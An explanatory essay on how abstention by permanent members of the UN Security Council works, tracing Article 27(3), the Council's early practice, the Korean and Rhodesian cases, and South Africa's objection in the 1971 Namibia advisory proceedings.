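# Abstention by Permanent Members of the UN Security Council: The Namibia Opinion and Its Use Against a Great Power's Partner

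## How the Security Council votes and what counts as an abstention

The United Nations Security Council is the fifteen-member body to which the UN Charter gives the main responsibility for international peace and security. It can impose sanctions on a state or authorise others to use force against it. It has five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, but a permanent member can block a resolution by voting against it, however many others are in favour. If a permanent member abstains instead, the resolution may still pass. The International Court of Justice endorsed that practice in 1971, in an advisory opinion on Namibia. A permanent member is unlikely to vote for measures against its partner, meaning a state that it arms, finances or protects diplomatically.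 The outcome therefore depends largely on whether it votes against the measures or abstains.

### The voting rule

Under Article 27 of the Charter, the Council's procedural decisions need any nine votes, so no member can block them alone. All other decisions, which diplomats call substantive, need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". *GA Res. 76/262 on a Standing Mandate for a General Assembly Debate* notes that the word "veto" does not appear in the Charter. The term is shorthand for the effect of that "concurring votes" phrase in Article 27(3). Lawyers once disputed whether "concurring" requires all five permanent members to vote in favour, but in practice the Council requires only that none of them vote against.

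The United Nations' *Article 27*, the official survey of the Council's early practice, lists the matters that members have treated as procedural without objection, including the agenda, the order of business and adjournment. Invitations to outsiders are also procedural, though members have sometimes disputed this. In September 1950 the Council invited the People's Republic of China, which did not yet hold China's seat, to a debate on Taiwan. The vote was seven to three, with two permanent members against, and a decision then needed only seven votes. Sending a deadlocked question to the General Assembly is procedural too.

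An investigation, on the other hand, is generally substantive. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, which drew up the Charter, the sponsoring governments argued that even an inquiry may start a chain of events that ends in enforcement. They added that if members disagree about whether an important matter is procedural, that preliminary question also needs the permanent members' concurrence. A permanent member could thus vote no twice, first to keep the matter substantive and then to defeat it. Permanent members' negative votes decided the preliminary question this way three times between 1946 and 1948. The device failed in the Taiwan case, when the Council's president, a British diplomat, declared the matter procedural over the Chinese Nationalist delegate's objection and nobody overruled him.

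### Five ways of withholding a yes

A veto is a permanent member's vote against a substantive draft that has at least nine votes in favour. If the draft has fewer than nine, it fails for lack of support and the negative vote is not a veto. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by the research organisation Security Council Report, counts 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments from the UN's founding to the end of 2025. *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that China and Russia have since cast two more, against a panel of experts to monitor sanctions on Iran, and that the General Assembly debated these vetoes on 1 October 2026.

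A voluntary abstention is a member's choice to vote neither way when no rule obliges it to abstain. It does not block a draft, even when it comes from a permanent member. The United Nations counts 64 apparently substantive decisions that the Council adopted between 1946 and 1954 with at least one permanent member abstaining. But an abstention does not count toward the nine votes a draft needs, so a draft fails even without a veto if seven of the fifteen members withhold their support. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*, an update to their manual on Council procedure, list three drafts that failed for lack of votes while four permanent members abstained: on Bosnia in 1993, Lebanon in 1996 and the Middle East in 2000.

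An obligatory abstention has the same effect on the count as a voluntary one, but the Charter requires it of a member that is party to the dispute under discussion. Governments accepted from the start that an obligatory abstention could not defeat a draft resolution, and disagreed only about whether a voluntary one could.

Non-participation means that a member is present but does not vote. The record lists it separately from abstention, and a government may prefer it as a way to distance itself from the proceedings as a whole. It has the same effect on the result as abstention, because it counts as neither a yes vote nor a veto.

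Finally, a permanent member may be absent. The Soviet Union stayed away from the Council from January to 1 August 1950 to protest the Nationalist government's hold on China's seat. In June and July the remaining members adopted the resolutions on the war in Korea. Moscow called them illegal because two permanent members had been absent, the Soviet Union and the government it recognized as China's. Other members replied that absence is not a negative vote and that the Council already treated it like abstention, and they continued to treat the resolutions as valid.

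### When a member must abstain

The second half of Article 27(3) makes abstention compulsory in one class of case, providing that "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting". The rule is meant to keep a state from judging its own case. It covers decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, where the Council investigates disputes and recommends ways to settle them, and under Article 52(3), on settlement through regional organisations. It does not cover Chapter VII, under which the Council imposes sanctions or authorises force, so a permanent member may veto sanctions against itself without breaking this rule.

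Security Council Report's *In Hindsight*, a short history of the rule, sets out four conditions that must all hold before a member is required to abstain. The decision must be substantive, it must fall under Chapter VI or Article 52(3), there must be a dispute, and the member must be a party to it. Members have argued over each of these conditions. An elected member's failure to abstain has little effect because it has no veto, so the rule matters mainly for the five permanent members.

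Compliance was fairly common at first. Security Council Report counts eight cases between 1946 and 1951: four by India, three by the United Kingdom and one by Egypt. Counts of individual votes are much higher because a single case could involve several drafts and amendments. Britain abstained eleven times in 1947 on Egypt's complaint alone. Even then, governments disliked admitting that they were bound to abstain. When Syria and Lebanon complained about France and Britain in February 1946, the two powers denied that the question was a dispute but abstained anyway, "without prejudice" to that point.

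An episode from 1951 shows how the rule began to weaken. Israel had complained about Egypt's restrictions on shipping in the Suez Canal. Egypt, which was not on the Council that year, argued that France, the Netherlands, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States should abstain because they had sent it similar complaints. The five answered that the parties were Israel, which had brought the complaint, and Egypt, against which it was brought. They also warned that a broader definition would paralyse the Council. Five abstentions would have left only six of the eleven members to vote, and a resolution needed seven votes. Egypt proposed putting the question to the International Court of Justice, but no Council member sponsored the proposal, and all five voted for the resolution.

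After that, observance mostly stopped. Milano (2015), in *Russia's veto in the Security Council*, identified 16 failures to abstain between 1952 and 1990, a figure that Security Council Report repeats. Argentina, however, cited the rule in June 1960 when it did not vote on resolution 138, about Israel's seizure of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann in Argentina. Britain also took no part in a 1980 vote on Southern Rhodesia, which it was then administering, but did not give the rule as its reason.

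Russia's vetoes on Ukraine revived discussion of the duty to abstain. When Russia blocked a draft on the Crimean referendum in March 2014, no Council member mentioned the duty when explaining its vote. Security Council Report suggests that the other four permanent members may have kept quiet to protect their own votes in future disputes, which seems likely enough. After the full-scale invasion of 2022, Norway, then an elected member, said that Russia should have abstained. Liechtenstein made the same complaint in the General Assembly in 2025, according to the UN summary of the debate. At a Council debate in November 2025, nine speakers from outside the Council, two of them speaking for groups of states, called for adherence to the rule, but no Council member did.

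The legal scholar Akira Kato (2025) argues in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council* that the duty to abstain has not lapsed through disuse, because no tacit agreement or custom ended it. Security Council Report quotes this finding. It seems the better view of the law, since so many states keep protesting the duty's disuse, but it does not supply a remedy. The German-language article *Das Veto in eigener Sache* also argues for a duty to abstain but concedes that the legal consequences of a breach are unclear. A veto cast in breach of the duty still takes effect if the rest of the Council lets the vote stand.

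Bhattacharjee (2026) argues in *The Judge Who Armed the War* that the abstention rule could apply to a patron as well as a combatant. In November 2024 fourteen members voted for a draft urging the two sides in Sudan's war to stop fighting, and Russia vetoed it. Bhattacharjee holds that Russia's deep material and strategic stakes in the war made it a party, and that the draft belonged under Chapter VI because it made recommendations and threatened no enforcement. Bhattacharjee also cites Russia's complaint that the draft bypassed Sudan's sovereign government, arguing that this objection would make sense only outside Chapter VII. This last step is weak, since a government can object to intrusion on sovereignty under either chapter. A wider difficulty is that, by the test the five members used in 1951, a state that merely backs one side is not a party. Council members have since discussed whether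 heavy military and diplomatic support should count, but they have not settled the question. Even if Bhattacharjee's reading were fully accepted, the patron could still veto sanctions.

In March 2026 Security Council Report set out several ways to revive the duty to abstain. The General Assembly could define "party to a dispute" in a resolution, or ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. States drafting Council resolutions could name Chapter VI in the text, so that nobody could later claim the rule did not apply. Governments could also sign a joint pledge to abstain when they are parties. Four days after that report, Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft Assembly resolution. According to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the draft defines the term, calls on Council members to apply it and invites the Council to report to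 the Assembly when it does. *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* (Gaston, 2026) notes that the sponsors had not put the draft to a vote during the Assembly session that ended in September. Adoption would not bind the Council, and for now permanent members in practice choose whether to abstain.

### How many majorities can carry a resolution

We can see how much it matters that a voluntary abstention does not block a substantive draft by counting the different sets of members whose yes votes could carry one. The figures below are our own calculations.

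Suppose first that all five permanent members had to vote yes. A draft would then need at least four of the ten elected members as well. There are 210 ways to choose four members from ten, 252 ways to choose five, and so on up to the single way of choosing all ten:

210 + 252 + 210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 848

Now suppose that an abstention does no harm. Any nine or more of the fifteen members will do, provided that no permanent member votes against:

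5,005 + 3,003 + 1,365 + 455 + 105 + 15 + 1 = 9,949

The second total is nearly twelve times the first. It breaks down as follows by the number of permanent members in favour.

| Permanent members voting yes | Elected members needed | Sets of yes-voters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | at least 4 | 848 |
| 4 | at least 5 | 3,190 |
| 3 | at least 6 | 3,860 |
| 2 | at least 7 | 1,760 |
| 1 | at least 8 | 280 |
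| 0 | at least 9 | 11 |

All these sets are possible, but most have never occurred and many never will. The right-hand column also understates what the elected members must do. For each permanent member that abstains, one more elected member must vote in favour, so a resolution on which several permanent members abstain needs the support of nearly all ten elected members.

Resolution 2504 of 10 January 2020, which renewed permission for aid to enter Syria through two border crossings, passed with only one permanent member in favour. France and the ten elected members cast the eleven votes for it, while China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States abstained for differing reasons. Sievers and Daws report that some observers wondered whether the resolution would have stood if France had also abstained, leaving no permanent member to "concur". They answer that it would, and cite a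 precedent.

That precedent is resolution 344, of 15 December 1973, on a proposed peace conference for the Middle East. All ten elected members voted for it, China did not take part in the vote, and the other four permanent members abstained. The Council treated the resolution as adopted. The ten members who voted for it are one of the 11 sets in the bottom row, which consist of the ten possible groups of nine elected members and the one group of all ten.

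Until the end of 1965, no resolution could pass without a yes vote from at least one permanent member, whether or not an abstention counted as a veto. The Council had eleven members, six of them elected, and a resolution needed seven votes. Resolution 202, on Southern Rhodesia, passed in 1965 with the minimum of one permanent member's vote. China and the six elected members voted for it, while France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States abstained. The enlargement that followed added four elected seats but raised the threshold by only two votes, to nine. The ten elected members could then pass a resolution without a yes vote from any permanent member, provided none vetoed it, a case the drafters at San Francisco had no need to consider.

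## Two readings of "concurring votes"

Article 27(3) of the Charter requires an "affirmative vote" of nine members, or seven before the Council grew in 1965, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". On the strict reading, all five permanent members must vote yes, so any abstention among them defeats the draft. On the looser reading, which the Council follows, the phrase refers only to permanent members that vote for or against a draft, so a permanent member can block it only by voting against it. The wording favours the strict reading more than most modern accounts suggest. The looser reading prevailed because the Council began to apply it within months of its first meeting and all five permanent members came to depend on it.

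### The wording

The strict reading starts from ordinary English. The "concurring votes" form part of an "affirmative vote", so they must themselves be affirmative. A member that abstains has not voted for the resolution, and abstaining is hardly concurring. The drafters also knew how to leave abstainers out of a count, since under Article 18 the General Assembly decides by a majority "of the members present and voting". Article 27(3) lacks those words, and the looser reading in effect adds them.

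The other language versions strengthen the case for requiring every permanent member to vote in favour. Article 111 makes the Chinese, French, Russian, English and Spanish texts equally authentic. The French text of Article 27(3) uses the phrase "dans lequel sont comprises les voix de tous les membres permanents" (the majority must include the votes of all the permanent members). The Spanish text has "los votos afirmativos de todos los miembros permanentes" (the affirmative votes of all the permanent members), which leaves even less room for treating an abstention as a concurring vote. The Russian and Chinese texts also contain a word for "all", which only the English text lacks.

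The best textual argument that a permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution works only in English. Kunz, in *Legality of the Security Council Resolutions of June 25 and 27, 1950* (1951), takes it from the jurist Hans Kelsen. Articles 108 and 109, on amending the Charter, require ratification by two thirds of the members, including "all the permanent members". The English text of Article 27(3) has no "all", so perhaps it means only the permanent members that are present and vote. The French and Spanish texts use the equivalent of "all" in both places, so the contrast disappears.

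McDougal and Gardner, in *The Veto and the Charter* (1951), concede in a footnote that several of the Charter's foreign-language texts contain "all", but they cite the practice of the League of Nations in reply. The League's Covenant required the agreement of "all the Members of the League represented at the meeting". An abstaining member is represented at the meeting, yet the League consistently disregarded abstentions, and its Council later wrote this practice into its rules. In 1939 the Council expelled the Soviet Union under a clause that required the concurrence of all the other members represented on it. Four members abstained and two were absent, and not even the Soviet Union challenged the vote. This is a good answer because diplomats in 1945 had worked for two decades with a unanimity rule that contained the word "all" and tolerated abstentions.

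A further argument comes from the second half of Article 27(3), which obliges a party to a dispute to abstain. If "concurring votes" always meant five yes votes, a permanent member that obeyed this rule would defeat the draft resolution. Benjamin Cohen, the counselor of the US State Department, made the point in a memorandum of April 1946. In *The Effect of Abstention From Voting*, he reasoned that if the Council can act without a permanent member's concurrence when the member must abstain, it has no sound reason to require that concurrence when the member chooses to abstain. A strict reader can reply that the drafters made one exception and so meant no others. The obligatory abstention shows that the phrase cannot mean all five in every case, but it does not settle what happens when a member abstains by choice.

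### The unanswered question at San Francisco

On 7 June 1945 the four governments sponsoring the San Francisco conference (China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint statement on voting. It is the main evidence that the drafters intended the strict rule. The four wrote that permanent members could not be expected to take on an obligation to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred". They also assured the smaller states that the five permanent members could not act alone, since any decision would need the "concurring votes" of at least two elected members. Here the phrase can only mean yes votes, and two elected members are enough to reach the required seven only if all five permanent members vote yes.

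McDougal and Gardner point to other passages in the same statement, in which the sponsors promised that the new formula would leave the Council less open to obstruction than the League had been and denied that they were giving themselves any new right. A League member could not block a decision by staying away, so McDougal and Gardner argue that allowing a permanent member to do so would have created such a right. The same reasoning applies to abstention, which the League also disregarded.

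El Salvador's delegate asked whether an abstention would count as a veto, and said he could not decide whether to propose an amendment until he had an answer. Australia's delegate thought that all five permanent members would have to vote yes, but agreed that the question should go to the sponsors, who received it in writing and never replied. Canada then proposed a majority of members "present and voting", which might have settled the matter. The Soviet delegate objected that the amendment would cause difficulties, and Canada withdrew it. The great powers had agreed the formula at Yalta only after hard bargaining and did not want to reopen it.

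They may also have had an answer they preferred not to give. The UN lawyer Yuen-li Liang, in *Abstention and Absence of a Permanent Member* (1950), cites an unofficial report that the four sponsors and France discussed the question privately and decided that a voluntary abstention would block a resolution. McDougal and Gardner dismiss the report as uncorroborated, but a memorandum by Cohen offers some corroboration. Cohen, an official arguing for the opposite rule, admitted that informal committee discussion at San Francisco had "looked the other way", and he had no reason to invent this. Sievers and Daws find, however, that the five went on debating the point among themselves at San Francisco and afterwards, and sometimes changed their minds.

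A private understanding therefore probably existed, though not a firm one. It is poor evidence of what the Charter means, because some fifty states made the treaty and most of them never heard of the understanding. El Salvador held back a possible amendment while it waited for the sponsors' answer, and it would be unfair to hold it to an answer they did not share.

Even so, the first commentators read the text strictly. Liang lists Kelsen's 1946 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, the first edition of Goodrich and Hambro's standard commentary on the Charter (1946), and an article by Norman Padelford from as late as 1948. In their 1949 edition, Goodrich and Hambro dropped their categorical statement and recorded instead that the Council did not count abstentions as negative votes. Kelsen accepted in his 1950 book that the wording could be read either way. The text stayed the same in those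 years, so the Council's conduct evidently changed their minds.

### How the Council settled the point

The Soviet Union was the first permanent member to abstain rather than veto a draft. On 29 April 1946 the Council voted on a draft to set up a subcommittee of inquiry into a complaint about General Franco's government in Spain. The Soviet representative said that his vote against the draft "would make its adoption impossible" and that he would therefore abstain. He was treating the draft as substantive, since nobody can veto a procedural one, and abstention as a way to let it through. The Council declared it adopted as resolution 4.

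A single case did not establish a rule. That August the Soviet representative said that he would not support Transjordan's application for membership. Australia's delegate took this to mean that the application would fail, and China's delegate asked whether a member could abstain and have its abstention count as neutral. Later in 1946 a Soviet delegate told a General Assembly committee that a permanent member invoked the unanimity rule by abstaining. This contradicted his government's conduct over Spain. Liang records both episodes. In December the Assembly asked the permanent members to stop the veto from impeding the Council, and abstaining was an easy way for them to show that they were willing to comply.

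The United States committed itself to the view that abstention is not a veto in 1947, when the Soviet Union proposed a special commission to supervise aid to Greece. The American delegate opposed the draft but said he would abstain, out of regard for a practice that had become "a very good practical construction of Article 27". The draft received only two votes, so no veto was needed to defeat it.

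On 1 August 1947, in a debate on Indonesia, the British representative said that he would abstain and did not want his abstention treated as a veto. The Council's Syrian president replied that it was "now jurisprudence in the Security Council" that an abstention is not a veto, and that the concurring votes are those of the permanent members who take part in the voting. No member challenged this full statement of the looser reading, which came fifteen months after the vote on Spain.

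The other permanent members soon had abstentions of their own on the record. Sievers and Daws give one example for each:

| Resolution | Date | Subject | Permanent member abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29 April 1946 | Spain | Soviet Union |
| 30 | 25 August 1947 | Indonesia | United Kingdom |
| 51 | 3 June 1948 | Kashmir | China |
| 63 | 24 December 1948 | Indonesia | France |
| 66 | 29 December 1948 | Palestine | United States |

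Not all of these concessions were trivial. Resolution 63 called for an end to the fighting in Indonesia and the release of the Indonesian leaders the Dutch had arrested. France, a colonial power with close ties to the Netherlands, abstained, and on the strict reading its abstention would have blocked the resolution.

The last open dispute inside the Council came on 4 March 1949, when it voted nine to one, with one permanent member abstaining, to recommend Israel for UN membership. The Council's president, a Cuban, declared the resolution adopted. Some elected members doubted his interpretation, and one objection was that the Council could not create principles that modified the Charter, but nobody formally challenged the ruling. Pakistan and Iraq raised the matter again in the Assembly, which admitted Israel anyway. Argentina's José Arce protested for years that a permanent member's abstention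 was a "hidden veto", and that treating it otherwise amended the Charter without acknowledging it.

The text supported Arce, but by then the strict reading would have cast doubt on many of the Council's past decisions. McDougal and Gardner estimate that a permanent member had abstained on nearly four fifths of the substantive decisions that the Council took from 1946 to the end of 1949. *The Practice of Voluntary Abstentions by Permanent Members of the Security Council* (Stavropoulos 1967) lists 87 numbered resolutions up to December 1966 on all or part of which a permanent member had abstained. They include the resolutions that launched the UN operation in the Congo in 1960 and the peacekeeping force in Cyprus in 1964, as well as recommendations to admit twenty-one states, sixteen of them in a single package in 1955. According to Stavropoulos, the UN's record of Council practice lists no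 discussion of the point after 1949.

The Council never wrote the practice down as a rule. According to the United Nations survey of the early years, one permanent member proposed such a rule of procedure to the Council's Committee of Experts, but the committee made no recommendation. The practice therefore depended on repetition and on the members' acceptance of the results.

### Korea and the absent member

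The Korean War resolutions of June and July 1950 were a harder case because the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council, so it was absent rather than abstaining. An absent member may not even have seen the draft, whereas a member that abstains has the text and deliberately lets it pass.

The most important vote, the 27 June recommendation of military help for South Korea, also passed with the minimum number of votes. Kunz gives the result as seven in favour and one against, with India and Egypt taking neither side. One of the seven votes came from the Chinese Nationalist delegate, whom Moscow did not recognise. On the Soviet view, the resolution therefore had only six valid votes and would have failed even if a permanent member's absence did not block it.

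The international lawyer Leo Gross argued in 1951 that the resolutions were invalid, and McDougal and Gardner wrote their article largely to refute him. Gross held that the text required the votes of all five and that "mere practice" could not change it. He could tolerate abstention as a disguised form of consent to the action that would follow, but he held that a member that stayed away and publicly declared its opposition had not consented.

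McDougal and Gardner reply that abstention may not be consent either, since a member may oppose a resolution and abstain only because it fears being blamed for blocking it alone. Nor is absence always opposition, since the Soviet delegate had walked out over China, and it would be odd to infer that he opposed everything the Council did for the next six months. They are right that a legal rule should not depend on guesses about a government's state of mind. Their other points are weaker. They write in open defence of the Korean campaign and rely heavily on the principle that a treaty should serve its main purpose, which they take to be collective security. But the veto had its own purpose, to keep the organisation from being used against a great power or without its agreement.

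The precedents gave the majority only limited support. The State Department claimed that absence was "clearly analogous" to abstention. Kunz, who thought the resolutions valid, called that untenable, because a precedent about abstention covers only abstention. He relied instead on a resolution on Iran that the Council adopted in the spring of 1946 after the Soviet delegate had walked out. The delegate did not dispute its legality when he returned. But members had defended the decisions on Iran partly as procedural, which would mean that no permanent member's vote was needed. A case from December 1948 concerned the absence of Ukraine, an elected member without a veto. The closest precedents came from the boycott itself. McDougal and Gardner count at least two clearly substantive resolutions that the Council passed in the Soviet Union's absence before the Korean ones. Moscow did not object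 to those on the ground of its absence, though it had announced in January that it would treat as illegal any decision in which the Nationalist delegate took part.

Article 28 provides a stronger argument against treating absence as a veto. It requires the Council to be able to function continuously, and every member to "be represented at all times" at UN headquarters for that purpose. If a permanent member could stop all substantive business by staying at home, it would gain from breaking that duty. The Soviet protest was also awkward for Moscow. Its cable of 29 June said that a decision needed the concurring votes of "all five permanent members", a test that would also void resolution 4 and every other measure passed with the Soviet Union abstaining. When the Soviet delegate returned in August, he acted as if the Council were competent, presiding over it and later vetoing the reappointment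 of the Secretary-General.

The Korean resolutions survived because Article 28 supported them, 53 states endorsed them, and the Soviet Union gave up its boycott. These reasons have little to do with abstention, so a lawyer could accept the looser reading when a permanent member is present and abstains, but still doubt it when the member is absent.

### Portugal's challenge

The practice met its first serious legal challenge in more than a decade over Southern Rhodesia, a British colony whose white minority government had declared independence in November 1965. Oil was reaching the colony through Beira, a port in Portuguese-ruled Mozambique. On 9 April 1966 the Council adopted resolution 221, which authorised the United Kingdom to stop tankers bound for Beira, by force if necessary. Ten members voted for it, none voted against, and five abstained, including France and the Soviet Union.

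Portugal, which was not on the Council, wrote to the Secretary-General that month to question the resolution's validity. The United Nations survey for 1959 to 1966 summarises the letter. Portugal argued that the doctrine that abstention is not a veto was contrary to the Charter, and that members had tolerated it only in the old Council of eleven and only for decisions outside Chapter VII. In the enlarged Council, a draft could pass even if all five permanent members abstained, which had not been possible before. South Africa entered a similar reservation that summer.

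Portugal had an obvious interest in the answer, but its own UN membership depended on a resolution on which two permanent members had abstained. That resolution admitted the sixteen states in the 1955 package. The letter's argument allowed for this, since admitting a member is not a Chapter VII decision, but the distinction does not hold up. Article 27(3) sets a single voting rule for "all other matters", and only the duty of parties to abstain varies with the chapter. The practice also already covered Chapter VII. In July 1948 the Council found that the fighting in Palestine was a threat to the peace under Article 39, the finding that allows it to act under Chapter VII, and ordered a ceasefire. The Soviet Union abstained on that resolution, resolution 54, which is on Stavropoulos's list.

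The Secretary-General replied in June that only the Council could interpret the Charter authoritatively on this point, but that a study by his Office of Legal Affairs did not support Portugal's view. The Council never debated the letter's argument as a general question. In December 1966 it imposed selective sanctions on Rhodesian trade in resolution 232, and permanent members again abstained. Portugal protested again, also without success.

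### Whether the practice survived the enlargement

Portugal's best point was about the Council's enlargement, and two lawyers took it up. Constantin Stavropoulos, the UN's Legal Counsel, published a defence of the practice in 1967. Gross (1968), in *Voting in the Security Council*, answered him and doubted that the old practice could simply carry over to the enlarged Council. He tied the question to Article 25, under which UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". A state might not have to obey a resolution if the vote on it was defective.

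Both sides appealed to the amendment of 1963, which took effect in 1965. It replaced "seven" with "nine" and left the rest of Article 27(3) alone. Gross concluded from the debates that nobody had intended to change the requirement of concurring votes. He added that no one had tried to clarify the effect of abstention either, and suspected a tacit agreement not to raise the question. He is probably right, but the silence on abstention helps his opponent more. By 1963 the working rule for well over a decade had been that an abstention does not block a decision, and a government that wanted to abandon that rule had every reason to say so. The permanent members' position already included the freedom to abstain without blocking when Pakistan's delegate told the Assembly that the amendment concerned only the Council's composition and did not affect that position.

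The second step in the argument is that, after the enlargement, a resolution no longer needed a yes vote from any permanent member. Before then, the five could defeat a draft they all disliked by abstaining together, without any of them having to veto it. They accepted the practice while they had that safeguard, and Gross could fairly ask whether their acceptance still counted once it was gone. It is also hard to read "including the concurring votes of the permanent members" as allowing a majority that contains no such votes.

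Stavropoulos cited resolution 202 of May 1965, which passed in the old Council with four permanent members abstaining. Gross thought a case with five abstentions was unlikely but did not rule it out. He also looked at why the four had abstained. France and Britain doubted that the Council was competent to act. The United States shared the doubt, though it endorsed most of the principles in the text. The Soviet Union found the resolution "obviously inadequate". These explanations seriously weaken the theory that abstention is disguised consent, since three of the governments let the Council act while doubting that it had the power to do so.

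Stavropoulos has the stronger argument on the arithmetic. If one yes vote from a permanent member was enough in May 1965, then "concurring votes" already did not mean all five. A strict reader who gives up that meaning has to say how many are required instead, and the text gives no basis for any number between none and five. The complaint about the lost safeguard is fairer, but the five permanent members gave up that safeguard knowingly. Under Article 108, the amendment could not take effect until all five had ratified it. Each kept the power to stop any draft by voting no, and they went on abstaining as before. The Beira resolution itself did not raise the difficulty, because China, Britain and the United States had all voted for it.

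Gross's remaining argument concerned the kind of change that had occurred. If practice had modified the treaty, he suggested, Article 27(3) would now read in one of two ways. It might require nine votes "without the negative vote of any of the permanent members", or it might keep the phrase about concurring votes and add that abstention "shall not be construed as a negative vote". Under the first version, a resolution could clearly pass with all five permanent members abstaining. The second still contains the words "including the concurring votes" and could be taken to require at least one. Nobody in 1968 could show which version the members had accepted. Stavropoulos thought the practical effect was the same whether one spoke of interpreting the Charter or modifying it. Gross disagreed, and whether practice can amend a treaty became one of the questions behind the Court's opinion of 1971.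 The case that worried Gross, in which no permanent member votes in favour, arose in 1973 with resolution 344 on the Middle East peace conference, though that resolution imposed no obligations.

### What the permanent members gained

The five permanent members guard the veto closely, but they gave up very little by accepting a reading that narrowed it. On either reading, a permanent member can block a substantive draft by voting against it. The strict reading would only have added the power to block a draft by abstaining, which would have let a member stop a measure while claiming never to have opposed it.

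In return, each permanent member gained a third option. Cohen thought it absurd that a permanent member should have to veto whatever it could not vote for. There are many such cases: a government may think a text badly drafted, doubt the Council's authority, or not want to condemn a friendly state. Under the strict reading it must either endorse the measure or veto it, while under the looser one it can also abstain, put its reservations on the record and, as McDougal and Gardner note, escape the blame for obstruction.

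Each permanent member also gained from the others' freedom to abstain. Britain wanted the authority to stop tankers off Beira, and on the strict reading it would have needed France and the Soviet Union to vote in favour. A permanent member that sponsors a resolution only has to persuade the other four not to vote against it, which is much less to ask than their support. All five also shared the risk of abandoning the practice, because a government that attacked it would have cast doubt on resolutions that it valued itself, as the Soviet Union did in its cable on Korea.

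The looser reading left states that relied on a permanent member's protection in a worse position, because their protector had to vote no publicly to block a measure, whereas on the strict reading it only had to withhold a yes vote. This affected Portugal in December 1969, when the Council considered Guinea's complaint that Portuguese forces had attacked its villages. Portugal's NATO allies France, Britain and the United States abstained rather than veto the draft, and China also abstained. The Soviet Union and eight elected members supplied the nine votes for resolution 275, which deplored the attacks and called on Portugal to stop.

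## What the International Court of Justice decided in 1971

The argument between Stavropoulos and Gross reached the International Court of Justice within three years, as a side issue in a case about South African rule in Namibia. In *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), usually called the Namibia opinion, the Court held in one paragraph that a permanent member's voluntary abstention does not stop the Security Council from adopting a resolution. Later in the opinion, it held that a Council decision binds every UN member, however it voted. This second holding matters just as much to a permanent member considering abstention.

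### How the question reached the Court

After the First World War, the League of Nations placed South West Africa, a former German colony, under South African administration. The arrangement, called a mandate, obliged South Africa to govern for the benefit of the inhabitants and to report to the League every year. The League dissolved in 1946, and South Africa denied that it owed those reports to the UN. In 1950 the Court advised that the mandate had survived and that the General Assembly had taken over the League's supervision. Ethiopia and Liberia later sued South Africa for breaking the mandate's terms, but in 1966 the Court dismissed their case because the two states had no legal right of their own to enforce those terms. That October the Assembly ended the mandate in resolution 2145.

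The Assembly had no power to make South Africa leave, so it turned to the Security Council. The resolutions that matter here passed without a negative vote, though permanent members abstained on every one of them:

| Resolution | Date | What the Council did | Votes in favour | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 264 | 20 March 1969 | Called on South Africa to withdraw | 13 | France, United Kingdom |
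| 269 | 12 August 1969 | Set a deadline of 4 October 1969 | 11 | Finland, France, United Kingdom, United States |
| 276 | 30 January 1970 | Declared South Africa's presence illegal | 13 | France, United Kingdom |
| 284 | 29 July 1970 | Asked the Court for an advisory opinion | 12 | Poland, Soviet Union, United Kingdom |

In resolution 276 the Council also declared that everything South Africa had done on Namibia's behalf since the mandate ended was invalid, and called on all states to avoid dealings that conflicted with that declaration. It set up a subcommittee to consider further steps. In the subcommittee, Finland proposed requesting an advisory opinion on the legal consequences for other states of South Africa's continued presence in Namibia. An advisory opinion answers a UN body's legal question and has no binding force of its own.

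The Secretary-General's written statement, published with the other pleadings in the International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa*, records Council members' views on requesting an advisory opinion. The Soviet delegate said that a request would create false hopes of a legal solution when the Council needed to act politically, and he still held the 1966 judgment against the Court. Britain was willing to ask about the territory's status as a whole, including the Assembly's power to end the mandate, but thought the Finnish question too narrow. Poland did not object to a request but considered political action more important. Zambia voted in favour despite some worry that the judges might cast doubt on the Assembly's resolutions. France, which had abstained on resolution 276, tried to have the reference to that resolution removed from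 the question. It failed but still voted for resolution 284, and its delegate suggested leaving the judges free to question whether the Assembly had lawfully revoked the mandate.

### South Africa's objection

South Africa argued that the Court had no valid request before it. It said resolution 284 lacked the concurring votes of all five permanent members because two had abstained. On this view, the Council had never adopted the resolution, so the Court had no competence to answer.

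In its written statement, which is in the same International Court of Justice volume, South Africa relied on the Charter's wording and on the understanding among the great powers at San Francisco. It also quoted Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, who by 1971 was President of the Court. As Pakistan's delegate in May 1949, he had told an Assembly committee that the Council had not validly recommended Israel for membership, because Britain had abstained.

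The more original part of the statement dealt with subsequent practice, meaning how the parties to a treaty apply it. South Africa accepted that this practice can help to explain a treaty, but only where the text is ambiguous and the practice has a single possible explanation. It quoted Percy Spender, a judge in a 1962 case about UN expenses, who had noted that the founding members were by then less than half of the membership. He doubted that their later conduct could fix the obligations of states that had joined since. South Africa also argued that the practice of a UN organ deserves no more weight than the conduct of the states that sit on it, and often less, because delegates are busy and tend to let a departure from the Charter pass unless it hurts their own government.

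If the Security Council's practice on abstentions could not be accepted as an interpretation of the phrase "concurring votes", it would have to be a modification of it, and the law of treaties largely supported South Africa's case against modification. The conference that drew up the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties considered a draft article allowing practice to modify a treaty, but its main committee deleted the article by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. South Africa also argued that the Charter's own amendment procedure, in Articles 108 and 109, excluded any informal amendment.

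However, South Africa damaged its case by conceding in the statement that UN members did not appear to have objected to the practice between about 1950 and 1965. It claimed only that the situation changed afterwards, and its evidence for this was slight. The footnotes in *International Court of Justice* (Nafziger 1971), a published selection from the written statements, cite only three protests: one by Portugal and one by South Africa in 1966, and another by South Africa in September 1969.

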